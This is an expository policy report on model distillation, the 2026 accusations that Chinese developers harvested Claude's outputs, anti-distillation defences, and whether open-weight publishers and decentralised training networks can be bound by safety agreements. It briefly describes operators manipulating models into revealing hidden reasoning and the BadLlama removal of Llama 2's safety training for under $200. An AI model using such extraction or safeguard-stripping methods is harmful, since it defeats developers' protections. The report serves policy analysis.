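Distillation began as a way for companies to shrink their own models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small *student* network on the probabilities that a large *teacher* gave to every possible answer. For example, a teacher might complete "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra at 90%, Sydney at 9% and Melbourne at 1%. Ordinary training data contains only the answer, Canberra, while the teacher's probabilities also show that Sydney is a more natural mistake than Melbourne.

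A network gives each possible answer i a raw score z_i, and this formula turns the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

T is the *temperature*, which is normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so that unlikely answers count for more. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's 90%, 9% and 1% become roughly 70%, 22% and 7%. If p_i is the teacher's probability for answer i and q_i is the student's, both at temperature T, training minimises the loss

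L = −(1 − w) T² Σ_i p_i ln q_i − w ln s.

Here s is the probability the student assigns to the correct answer at temperature 1, and w is a small weight. The first term is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, and the second rewards the student for being right. The factor T² keeps the first term from losing influence as the temperature rises.

On a test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a small one trained in the usual way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it also learned to match the large one's outputs. Another network trained to match the large one never saw a 3 during training, yet it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test once the researchers had corrected its bias against that answer.

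Rival companies usually can't match probabilities, because developers that sell access to a model don't reveal them in full, as Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Instead, a rival collects the model's written answers and trains its own model to predict them one token at a time. For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens y_1 to y_n, the loss is

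L = −Σ_t ln q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}).

Developers use the same loss function to train models on answers written by people. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, a rival can also use the stronger model to clean its training data, invent exercises or grade its own model's attempts.

A leader's written answers are most useful to a follower when they include the reasoning behind them. In an experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters solved 3% of a set of school arithmetic problems after training on questions and final answers. Training on worked solutions from three commercial models raised that to between 52% and 55%. The worked solutions helped much less on harder competition problems, where the score rose from 11% to between 12% and 16%. Some of the large gain on the arithmetic problems may have come from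 learning to write out the steps.

### What small students fail to learn

DeepSeek tried distillation on a larger scale with R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. It trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, and reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that they beat their original versions. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, compares R1 with four student models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, using two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and a test of PhD-level science (GPQA).

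| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so even the largest student model is about a twentieth of its size.

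Every student scored lower than R1 and fell much further behind on the harder tests. The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME. On GPQA, where each question has four options, it did little better than guessing. Someone who wants one narrow skill may therefore get most of it in a small, cheap model, while a developer that wants to match a leader's full range of abilities still needs a large one. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities.

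### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

Ho mainly asks whether a developer with a tenth of a leader's compute can compete at the frontier. Many Chinese and open-model companies are in roughly that position. The developer could try to out-invent the leader, replicate its inventions or learn from its models. But a technique that helps both equally leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

**Out-inventing the leader** is the only one of these that could put a follower ahead. A shortage of chips gives researchers a reason to look for more efficient methods, and DeepSeek has found some good ones. In its GRPO method, a model writes a group of answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. This raised one model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, with rewards only for correct answers in the right format. That stage of training did not use another model's answers,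 so the gain is hard to attribute to copying. Moonshot says changes to Kimi K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2.

Leaders also invent things, however, and they can run more experiments, which use most of the compute at AI companies. They also pay better. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Modern language models and reasoning models both came from companies with a lot of compute. Ho therefore expects the leaders, if anything, to invent faster than followers.

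**Replicating inventions** saves a follower some of the work of discovery. Economists call such benefits *knowledge spillovers*. They come through publications, gossip and people changing jobs, and sometimes just from knowing that something is possible. After Google DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2, a small academic team built a similar program within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. Their program scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and probably took about half as much compute to train. Several companies also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one.

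Even a follower that learned every secret on the day of a release would need perhaps three months to train a new model, and the leader would keep improving its own models in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy the results of other people's experiments. And spillovers run in both directions. In Interconnects, Lambert traces one family of designs from academic papers in late 2024 to models from Moonshot and Alibaba by mid-2026, and the leaders can use such published ideas too.

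**Learning from the leader's models** favours followers most, since a leader has less to learn from a weaker model. The evidence is patchy. Distilling R1 into Qwen2.5 saved several times the pre-training compute on GPQA and orders of magnitude more on MATH, but a single test can overstate a distilled model's ability. The open model Olmo 3 beat comparable open models across a wider range of tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only part of the method. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini may be several times smaller than GPT-5, yet voters preferred the larger model only 56% of the time.

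Distillation also leaves a lot of work to the follower. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and error on its own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute.

Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can shrink a tenfold gap in compute severalfold but probably cannot close it. If distillation cut the compute a follower needs to a quarter, a tenfold disadvantage would become a 2.5-fold one. With fixed budgets and training costs falling threefold a year, the follower's lag would shrink from 2.1 years to ten months. If costs fell 15-fold a year, the lag would shrink from ten months to four, which is close to Moonshot's actual lag. This calculation may count some of the benefit of distillation twice, because the higher estimates of how fast costs fall may already include it.

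### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made more than 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the companies got access through resellers. It identified the companies from network addresses and account data, among other evidence. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

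Lambert estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot would have collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens. That could help a good deal with the later stages of training, since Olmo 3's dataset for those stages contained 20 billion. DeepSeek would have collected 4 billion at most, which Lambert expected to have a negligible effect. CNAS argues that even a third of the total would far exceed the 6.4 billion tokens of written examples in R1's training, but the companies did not take equal shares, and DeepSeek's would have been smaller than that dataset.

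In September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, naming the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

The agencies draw this conclusion from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are stronger evidence of how much the companies wanted the data than of how much it helped them. Some details are also puzzling. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out, so it can have contributed only to later versions.

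The sharpest disagreement is over Kimi K3. Lambert wrote in July 2026 that distillation had contributed to it only to a "relatively small degree", if at all. The agencies later said that Moonshot had extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Both may be right, because Moonshot launched Kimi K3 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. That is long enough for Fable 5's data to improve the last stage of training, but much too short for it to account for the whole model. But Moonshot had allegedly been learning from older American models for about a year.

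Lambert also relies on judgment rather than measurement, basing his view on the quality of the model and his impressions of the people who built it. CNAS, which thinks distillation matters a great deal, concedes that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, and would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It also points out that Chinese models do better at coding and science than at abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce this pattern, but so would a decision to concentrate on the skills that customers pay for.

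Some Chinese responses support the accusers. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation is widespread. Two people's remarks can't establish how much six companies depend on it, though. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap with American AI may be widening, which would be surprising if copying were enough to close it.

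American companies benefit from that openness. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer open models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot on their cloud platforms. DeepSeek published R1's weights and much of its training method, including the learning rates, and American developers are free to build on them. Lambert adds that training on another company's model is common in American research too, and that although the companies' terms have long forbidden it for competitive purposes, no one has taken action against small developers. The Chinese campaigns differ in their scale and in the alleged use of false accounts.

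Distillation probably improves followers' models substantially in particular skills, such as coding, and less so overall. Without it, a company as capable as Moonshot would be further behind the leaders but still competing with them.

### How the leaders protect their models

The leaders now guard their models' reasoning above all. Google used to show users Gemini's reasoning but later hid it, and Lambert thinks this was probably for fear of distillation. Hiding the reasoning makes copying less effective but doesn't prevent it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on a coding benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

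Rivals have tried to extract the hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt that began in early July 2026, in which the operators manipulated the models into reproducing it. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that new methods had cut the data that distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of extracted reasoning tokens was "10 to 100 times lower" than before. OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation* in November. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning worked 54% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time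 on GPT-6.2 Astra.

Cutting the number of reasoning tokens a copying campaign can collect by a factor of a hundred would have a much bigger effect than cutting it by a factor of ten. If a campaign used to collect 100 billion tokens, a tenfold cut would leave it with 10 billion, which is more than DeepSeek needed to train the smaller models it distilled from R1. A hundredfold cut would leave 1 billion. Followers can also copy less protected models, or other Chinese models that already have the copied abilities.

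If distillation is as important as the American agencies believe, these defences should eventually make Chinese developers fall further behind. There was no sign of this by November 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was less time behind the leaders than Kimi K3 had been at its release. But Moonshot may have collected the data for the new model before the defences took effect.

### What copying does to the prospects for agreement

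A follower that copies is free riding on the leader's research. Ho says research costs are the main reason AI companies are not yet profitable, so a company that avoids some of these costs can charge less. It may also spend less on safety. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that a copied model can have the original's core abilities without its safety measures. Anthropic accuses Zhipu of copying the cyber capabilities of leading American models in this way. Followers can add their own safeguards, as DeepSeek did when it used 106,000 labelled examples to make R1 safer. But a leader that spends heavily on safety has less time to recover the expense if less careful rivals catch up within months.

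Copying also affects who would have to join an agreement to slow down. If distillation is the core of Chinese developers' strategy, as the American agencies say, a pause by the American leaders would soon leave those developers with no better model to learn from. If Lambert is right, Moonshot could keep advancing by itself, and the pause would not last unless Moonshot joined. By Ho's estimate, a follower that needed only a quarter of the usual compute to catch up would need the full amount to go further, so its progress would slow but not stop. The agencies' account therefore offers more hope for an agreement among a few leaders, although they present it as a reason for stronger defences.

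Those defences make it harder for the parties to an agreement to check on one another. An outside evaluator may need to see a model's reasoning to judge whether the model is safe. O'Shei objects that users need to see the reasoning too, because it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Developers could still show it to inspectors they trust, but few American companies would now trust a Chinese one. Anthropic recognises distillers by their huge numbers of repetitive prompts aimed at a narrow ability. Many safety tests use the same kind of prompts, so they could be mistaken for distillation.

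An evaluator may not know which version of a model it is testing. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. In June 2026, Anthropic announced hidden safeguards that would make Fable 5 less useful to people developing competing models (Willison, 2026). Anthropic expected them to affect only about 0.03% of traffic, but a rival trying to confirm Anthropic's claims about its model would quite likely be in that 0.03%.

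Followers have their own reasons for secrecy. An agreement on safety standards might require developers to open their training records to inspectors. A company that had used false accounts to collect Claude's answers for training would be giving them proof, perhaps while their government was considering sanctions. In April 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish foreign companies that extract the abilities of American models.

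Defending against distillation is a collective action problem for the leaders. Distillers are paying customers, and 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning them away. If its competitors don't do the same, distillers will move to them, and Anthropic will have lost that revenue for very little protection. The leaders have responded by cooperating. Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other AI companies and cloud providers, and the Frontier Model Forum has published common guidance. Fast followers have given the American leaders a reason to work together, but this cooperation is aimed at keeping out the Chinese companies that a longer pause would have to include.

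## Can an agreement bind people who download, modify or jointly train open models?

The companies accused of copying American models have owners, offices and governments, so they could sign an agreement, but most people who use their open models could not usefully do so. An agreement can bind a party only if the others know who it is, it has authority over the people whose conduct it promises, and the others can check that conduct. The party also needs something to lose, or nobody can punish it for breaking its word.

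A closed laboratory such as Anthropic meets all four conditions. Open developers range from companies that meet most of them to individuals who meet none.

### A company that publishes weights

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, eleven days after launching the model on its own service. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights are a 1.56-terabyte download. In *Kimi K3开放日*, a statement on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Moonshot said it hoped to speed up the spread of frontier AI and advance research.

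Moonshot also had commercial reasons to publish its weights. Within days of the launch, demand exceeded its computing capacity and the company stopped taking new subscribers. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that publishing weights lets a developer use computing capacity that other companies have built. Openness had also worked as advertising. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and China, reports that Moonshot's first model, which was closed, attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish its successors.

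The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* lets anyone run, modify and redistribute the model. A business that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially. Purely internal use needs no agreement. The only safety condition is that users obey the law. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that, on the day of the release, seven providers were already offering Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter.

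Moonshot could sign an agreement about its next model. It decides what to publish, its releases are public, and it could lose customers and the stock market listing it hopes for. It also has some authority over the large hosts, since it could make safety precautions a condition of their separate agreements with it. A host can pass such conditions on to its customers. The American company Databricks already forbids its customers to use Kimi models to build competing models, although that rule protects Moonshot's business, not the public.

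### Why nobody can undo a release

Suppose Moonshot promised in 2027 to withhold any model with a certain dangerous ability, and Kimi K3 then turned out to have it. Moonshot could take down the files and end its agreements with hosts, but it could not delete the copies people had already downloaded. Even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from companies defending open models, concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

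A promise of restraint covers only models that the developer has not yet published. An agreement to withhold a capability has to come before the first developer behind the frontier releases an open model that has it. The best open models are a few months behind the frontier, so governments may have only that long to negotiate after a leading developer discovers the danger.

Punishment is also less effective because a release cannot be undone. In the repeated games described earlier, the parties could punish a cheat and then go back to cooperating. After a forbidden release, renewed cooperation does not restore what the others lost. A party that wants to spread a model has to cheat only once, so the threat of punishment helps only if it deters that release.

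A developer cannot take back a model once it is published, so it may do better to wait and test the model first. Suppose that publishing brings benefits of 1 a month, and that there is a 5% chance the model has a flaw that would do harm of 200. Six months of testing would reveal the flaw but forgo benefits of about 6. This is less than the expected loss of 10, so waiting is worthwhile. If the chance of a flaw is only 2%, the expected loss is 4 and the developer should publish at once. But most of the harm would fall on other people, so a developer that counts only its own losses will publish too early.

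The tests also have to anticipate what others will do with the model for years afterwards, as tools and training methods improve. When somebody finds a new way to misuse a closed model, its developer can add a filter or suspend an account.

### Volunteers and anonymous modifiers

Volunteer groups can be easier to bind to an agreement than they sound. Marin, an open community laboratory, is backed by the non-profit Open Athena. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), Marin's largest project uses computing capacity donated by the family foundation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The model has 23 billion active parameters and will be trained on 18 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly six times the active parameters times the tokens, so the run should take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under half of Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5.

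Open Athena could sign an agreement, and its donors could withdraw their support if it broke one. Checking compliance would be easier than at any commercial laboratory, because Marin publishes its code, experiments and training logs, and anyone can watch the run live. But Open Athena couldn't stop contributors who disagreed with a pause from taking the published code and continuing elsewhere. They would need another donor, though, so an agreement with a collective is most useful when its work depends on one sponsor's chips.

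No agreement can bind someone who modifies an open model anonymously. Nobody can identify the person or monitor the work, and the person has no reputation to protect. The work can also be cheap. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. At most, an agreement can make dangerous models, or the chips to run them, harder for such a person to get.

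### How to train a model over the internet

People who each control a few chips can also train a model together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from a large company spreading one training run over several of its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches the second kind of run, across a dozen sites. A company training this way would still be a single party to any agreement.

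Chips that train a model together have to keep their copies of it synchronized. Normally each chip processes part of a batch of data and works out how the parameters should change, and then all the chips average their results before starting the next batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that if participants did this over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second, each exchange of results for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

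In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which makes the exchanges much rarer. Each participant r starts from the shared parameters θ, trains alone for a number of steps and arrives at its own version, θ_r. It then sends the others the difference, Δ_r = θ − θ_r. With R participants and a step size α, the new shared parameters are

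θ_new = θ − α × (1/R) Σ_r Δ_r.

Participants can train alone for up to 500 steps at a time with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic between them 500-fold. The loss grows with the number of participants, and going from one to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to reach the same quality.

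Later methods also shrink the messages. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained with one such method, SparseLoCo, which divides the differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent takes 14 bits, 2 for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each participant saves what it did not send and adds it to the next message. Because participants also exchanged messages only once every 30 steps, total traffic was about 4,400 times lower than with ordinary training.

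Google DeepMind's successor to DiLoCo, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, lets groups of chips keep training without waiting for one another. Douillard (2026) reports using it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In tests on Google's Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1%, against 64.4% with conventional training. Those links are much faster than a home connection, so the method mainly suits companies with several data centres.

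### How large are the decentralised runs?

The table shows the best-known runs, with compute estimated by the same rule of thumb as for Marin.

| Model | Organiser | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
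| Orion-100B | Macrocosmos | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ |

Orion-100B has the most parameters of any decentralized training run so far, and TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls it the largest. But Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days to save money, and Covenant-72B used roughly 700 times as much compute.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. An early version of Consilience scored 24.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was "a bit old fashioned in 2026" (*ImportAI 449*).

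At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Growth has since looked slower. Covenant-72B, from March 2026, used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, from November 2024, or about fivefold growth a year. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but at that rate decentralised training would never catch up.

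How far joint training can grow depends mostly on how many chips people will contribute. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, was the largest volunteer computing project. At its peak, its computers could have performed 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. The machines behind Bitcoin cost around $30 billion, and a similar investment in AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI thinks such runs are technically feasible but doubts that decentralised developers will gather a frontier amount of compute this decade.

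Some of the organisers have changed course. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 in a conventional data centre. After Consilience, Nous Research announced in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that it would move "from provability to performance" and train several new models in parallel.

Decentralised developers are therefore unlikely to break a limit on the speed of frontier development. They could more easily undermine an agreement to withhold a particular capability, because that does not require reaching the frontier. A training run the size of Folding@home would use over three times the compute used to train Kimi K2.5. Participants can also start from somebody else's open model. Prime Intellect did this with INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines helped to improve a model from Alibaba by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning suits slow connections because each machine can generate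 its attempts at problems separately.

### Could a training network sign?

Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant-72B training run without permission. The run used Bittensor, a network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency. A program called Gauntlet estimated how much each contribution improved the model and selected the best ones for the next update. The network could therefore reward and exclude anonymous participants. In principle, its operators could have used the same system to enforce a safety rule, if they had wanted one and could have stopped participants from leaving.

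But the operators may not stay in charge. In April 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, left Bittensor and accused one of its co-founders of controlling the supposedly decentralised network. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), participants then restarted Covenant AI's parts of the network from the public code, without a central operator. If Covenant AI had promised in March to pause training, its promise would not have bound the people running those parts in May. If Dare's accusation was true, however, the co-founder could have signed an agreement on Bittensor's behalf.

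The participants were also easier to find than the design suggests. BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to such networks, describes more than 70 anonymous participants on home internet connections. But Clark counts only about 20, and each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which TAO Daily prices at about $50 an hour. They exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company. A government that wanted to stop the run could have started with Cloudflare and the owners of the chips.

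Future networks may be harder to find. Orion-100B split the model between machines, so a participant needed only one older chip, costing $1.25 an hour. However, the test ran in five American data centres.

### What the law asks of open developers

The EU's AI Act has lighter rules for developers of open models. A company that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and to businesses that use their models. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk (in general, those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP). Developers of these models, open or closed, must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

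Kimi K3 probably falls outside the exemption on both counts. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence is not open-source if it requires some users to obtain a separate commercial agreement. Moonshot has not had to publish a compute figure, but it describes Kimi K3 as about three times the size of Kimi K2.5. If training compute grew in proportion, Kimi K3 used about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

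Someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it under the same guidelines only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Kimi K3, that would be nearly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about twelve times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. The threshold exempts small businesses that adapt a model to their own needs, but also the people most likely to make a model dangerous. Those people are still subject to criminal law, but it can be enforced only if they can be found.

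It is unclear how far the US government may restrict published weights. An export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of the most capable closed models but exempted published ones, and the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. The lawyer Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might treat downloading a model as a transfer of information, which the government has less power to block than a commercial transaction. Kimi K3's licence weakens that argument for large hosts, because a company that signs a contract with Moonshot is plainly doing business with it. Interconnected also argues that earning revenue from open models makes them possible to regulate.

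### Who could answer in their place?

Publishers of open models are the obvious parties for an agreement to bind, because only about five near-frontier developers publish the weights of large models. These companies can sign an agreement to test each model before release, and the people who later download it would not have to promise anything.

**Model-hosting sites** can remove a file or ask users to identify themselves. In 2022, Hugging Face, the largest such site, disabled downloads of a model trained on abusive forum posts. These measures stop casual users more than determined ones. When Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in early 2023, someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network within about a week.

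**Cloud companies** have more control over the use of the largest models. Kimi K3's weights take up slightly more memory than eight B200 chips provide, so most people who want to run it will have to rent chips or use somebody else's copy. Renting two eight-chip machines would cost about $100 an hour at TAO Daily's price. A criminal could afford that, but a cloud company can ask who is paying and watch for signs of misuse. These checks work less well for smaller models, which people can run at home, and for anyone who rents in a country that does not require them.

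States could accept responsibility for everyone on their territory. The best precedent is Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in April 2004, soon after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted to supplying nuclear technology to other countries. Terrorists and smugglers cannot join treaties on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution therefore required every state, including those that had never joined the treaties, to control exports, secure dangerous materials and outlaw attempts by non-state actors to obtain such weapons.

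The resolution is broad but weakly enforced. A committee collects reports from governments and arranges help for those that need it, but there is no fixed penalty for a state that does too little, and compliance has been uneven. Border guards and inspectors can at least look for uranium or a centrifuge, whereas anybody can copy a model file and send it abroad in hours.

Governments also agreed in 2004 that terrorists should not have nuclear weapons, but they do not agree about open models. China can veto a resolution, and its president, Xi Jinping, called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert takes Xi's speech to mean that the Chinese government sees no serious risk in present models, and he expects it to act if it finds one. A narrow resolution on models that help people make biological weapons would therefore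 be more likely to pass than a general one. Resolution 1540 already covers technology that is on national control lists and could be used to design such weapons, so a state could arguably bring a dangerous model under the resolution by adding the model to its list.

### The case for openness

More than 270 companies and organisations eventually signed the open letter of 24 July 2026, according to Microsoft. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Nous Research and Prime Intellect. At the time, American officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. Anthropic did not sign the letter. In its reply, it also opposed such a ban, arguing that people planning an attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, but it disputed part of the letter's case on safety.

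The signatories argue that openness lets many researchers examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, compares this to medicine and aviation, which became safer because outsiders could challenge mistakes. But finding a flaw in a published model does not remove it. Users of open-source software install a fix because they want it, while someone who wants a model for an attack will keep the old copy. Closed developers can fix their models and also invite outside testers, but they choose the testers and the terms. Konwinski has reason to distrust that arrangement, because Anthropic dropped its plan for hidden safeguards against people building competing models only after researchers objected.

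The letter also warns that a few closed models would be single points of failure. That is a good argument if the failure is a service breaking down or a company abusing its power, because customers can then turn to another model. But if the failure is the escape of a dangerous capability, each additional copy adds a place where it can escape, and safety depends on the least secure copy.

Konwinski worries more broadly that a handful of companies will decide who may work on advanced AI. Open weights only partly address this, because someone who downloads Kimi K3 still depends on Moonshot or another large company for the next model. Konwinski therefore wants a research commons with its own computing capacity, funded by public and philanthropic money, but accepts that its budget would not match those of the largest laboratories.

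The letter's most convincing argument is that open models increase competition, lowering prices and freeing customers from dependence on one supplier. Axios reported in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* that the five most-used models on OpenRouter in July 2026 were all Chinese and open-weight. But the signatories themselves say that most everyday work does not need a frontier model, and an investor told Axios that open models might eventually handle 95% of businesses' queries. An agreement to withhold only the few most dangerous models would therefore preserve most of these benefits. Lambert, a prominent defender of open models, thinks it is safest for the best models to stay closed for several months before open equivalents appear.

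Opinions differ most about whether open models help defenders. The signatories say that people who protect computer systems need models as good as the attackers'. Lambert adds that restrictions in one country would leave its defenders with guarded models while attackers elsewhere used unguarded ones. Anthropic gives a counterexample from biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, but producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Both views may be right, since a software company can fix a weakness in days.

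Some researchers argue that the risk of an open model should be judged by how much it adds to what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. The best-known example is a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, which Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, summarises as finding that language models had added very little to documented risks. The comparison with existing tools is the right one, but GLM-5.3 can write working attacks on a current browser, which the models of early 2024 could not do.

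On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). OpenAI signed the first letter, and its chief scientist, Pachocki, signed the second. The two positions are compatible as long as published models are not dangerous, because a limit on training stronger models leaves everyone free to use the existing ones.

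To address dangerous open models, Anthropic proposes mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. The duty would fall on companies that can sign an agreement, not on the people who download their models. But four of the five near-frontier developers that publish large models are Chinese, so the scheme would achieve little unless the Chinese government joined it.

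## Do models of an AI race predict more danger with more competitors?

A new developer can make AI more dangerous even if an agreement could work without its signature, because its presence may change how carefully the others behave. Several researchers have modelled this effect. Their models assume that there is no agreement and that each developer does what is best for itself, so the results suggest how much an agreement would have to change developers' behaviour. Most of the models predict more danger as competitors join, but one predicts the opposite.

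### A race in which only the winner's precautions count

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

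A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for *enmity*. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't mind who wins. The parameter µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety. If µ is large, a team gains little by cutting them.

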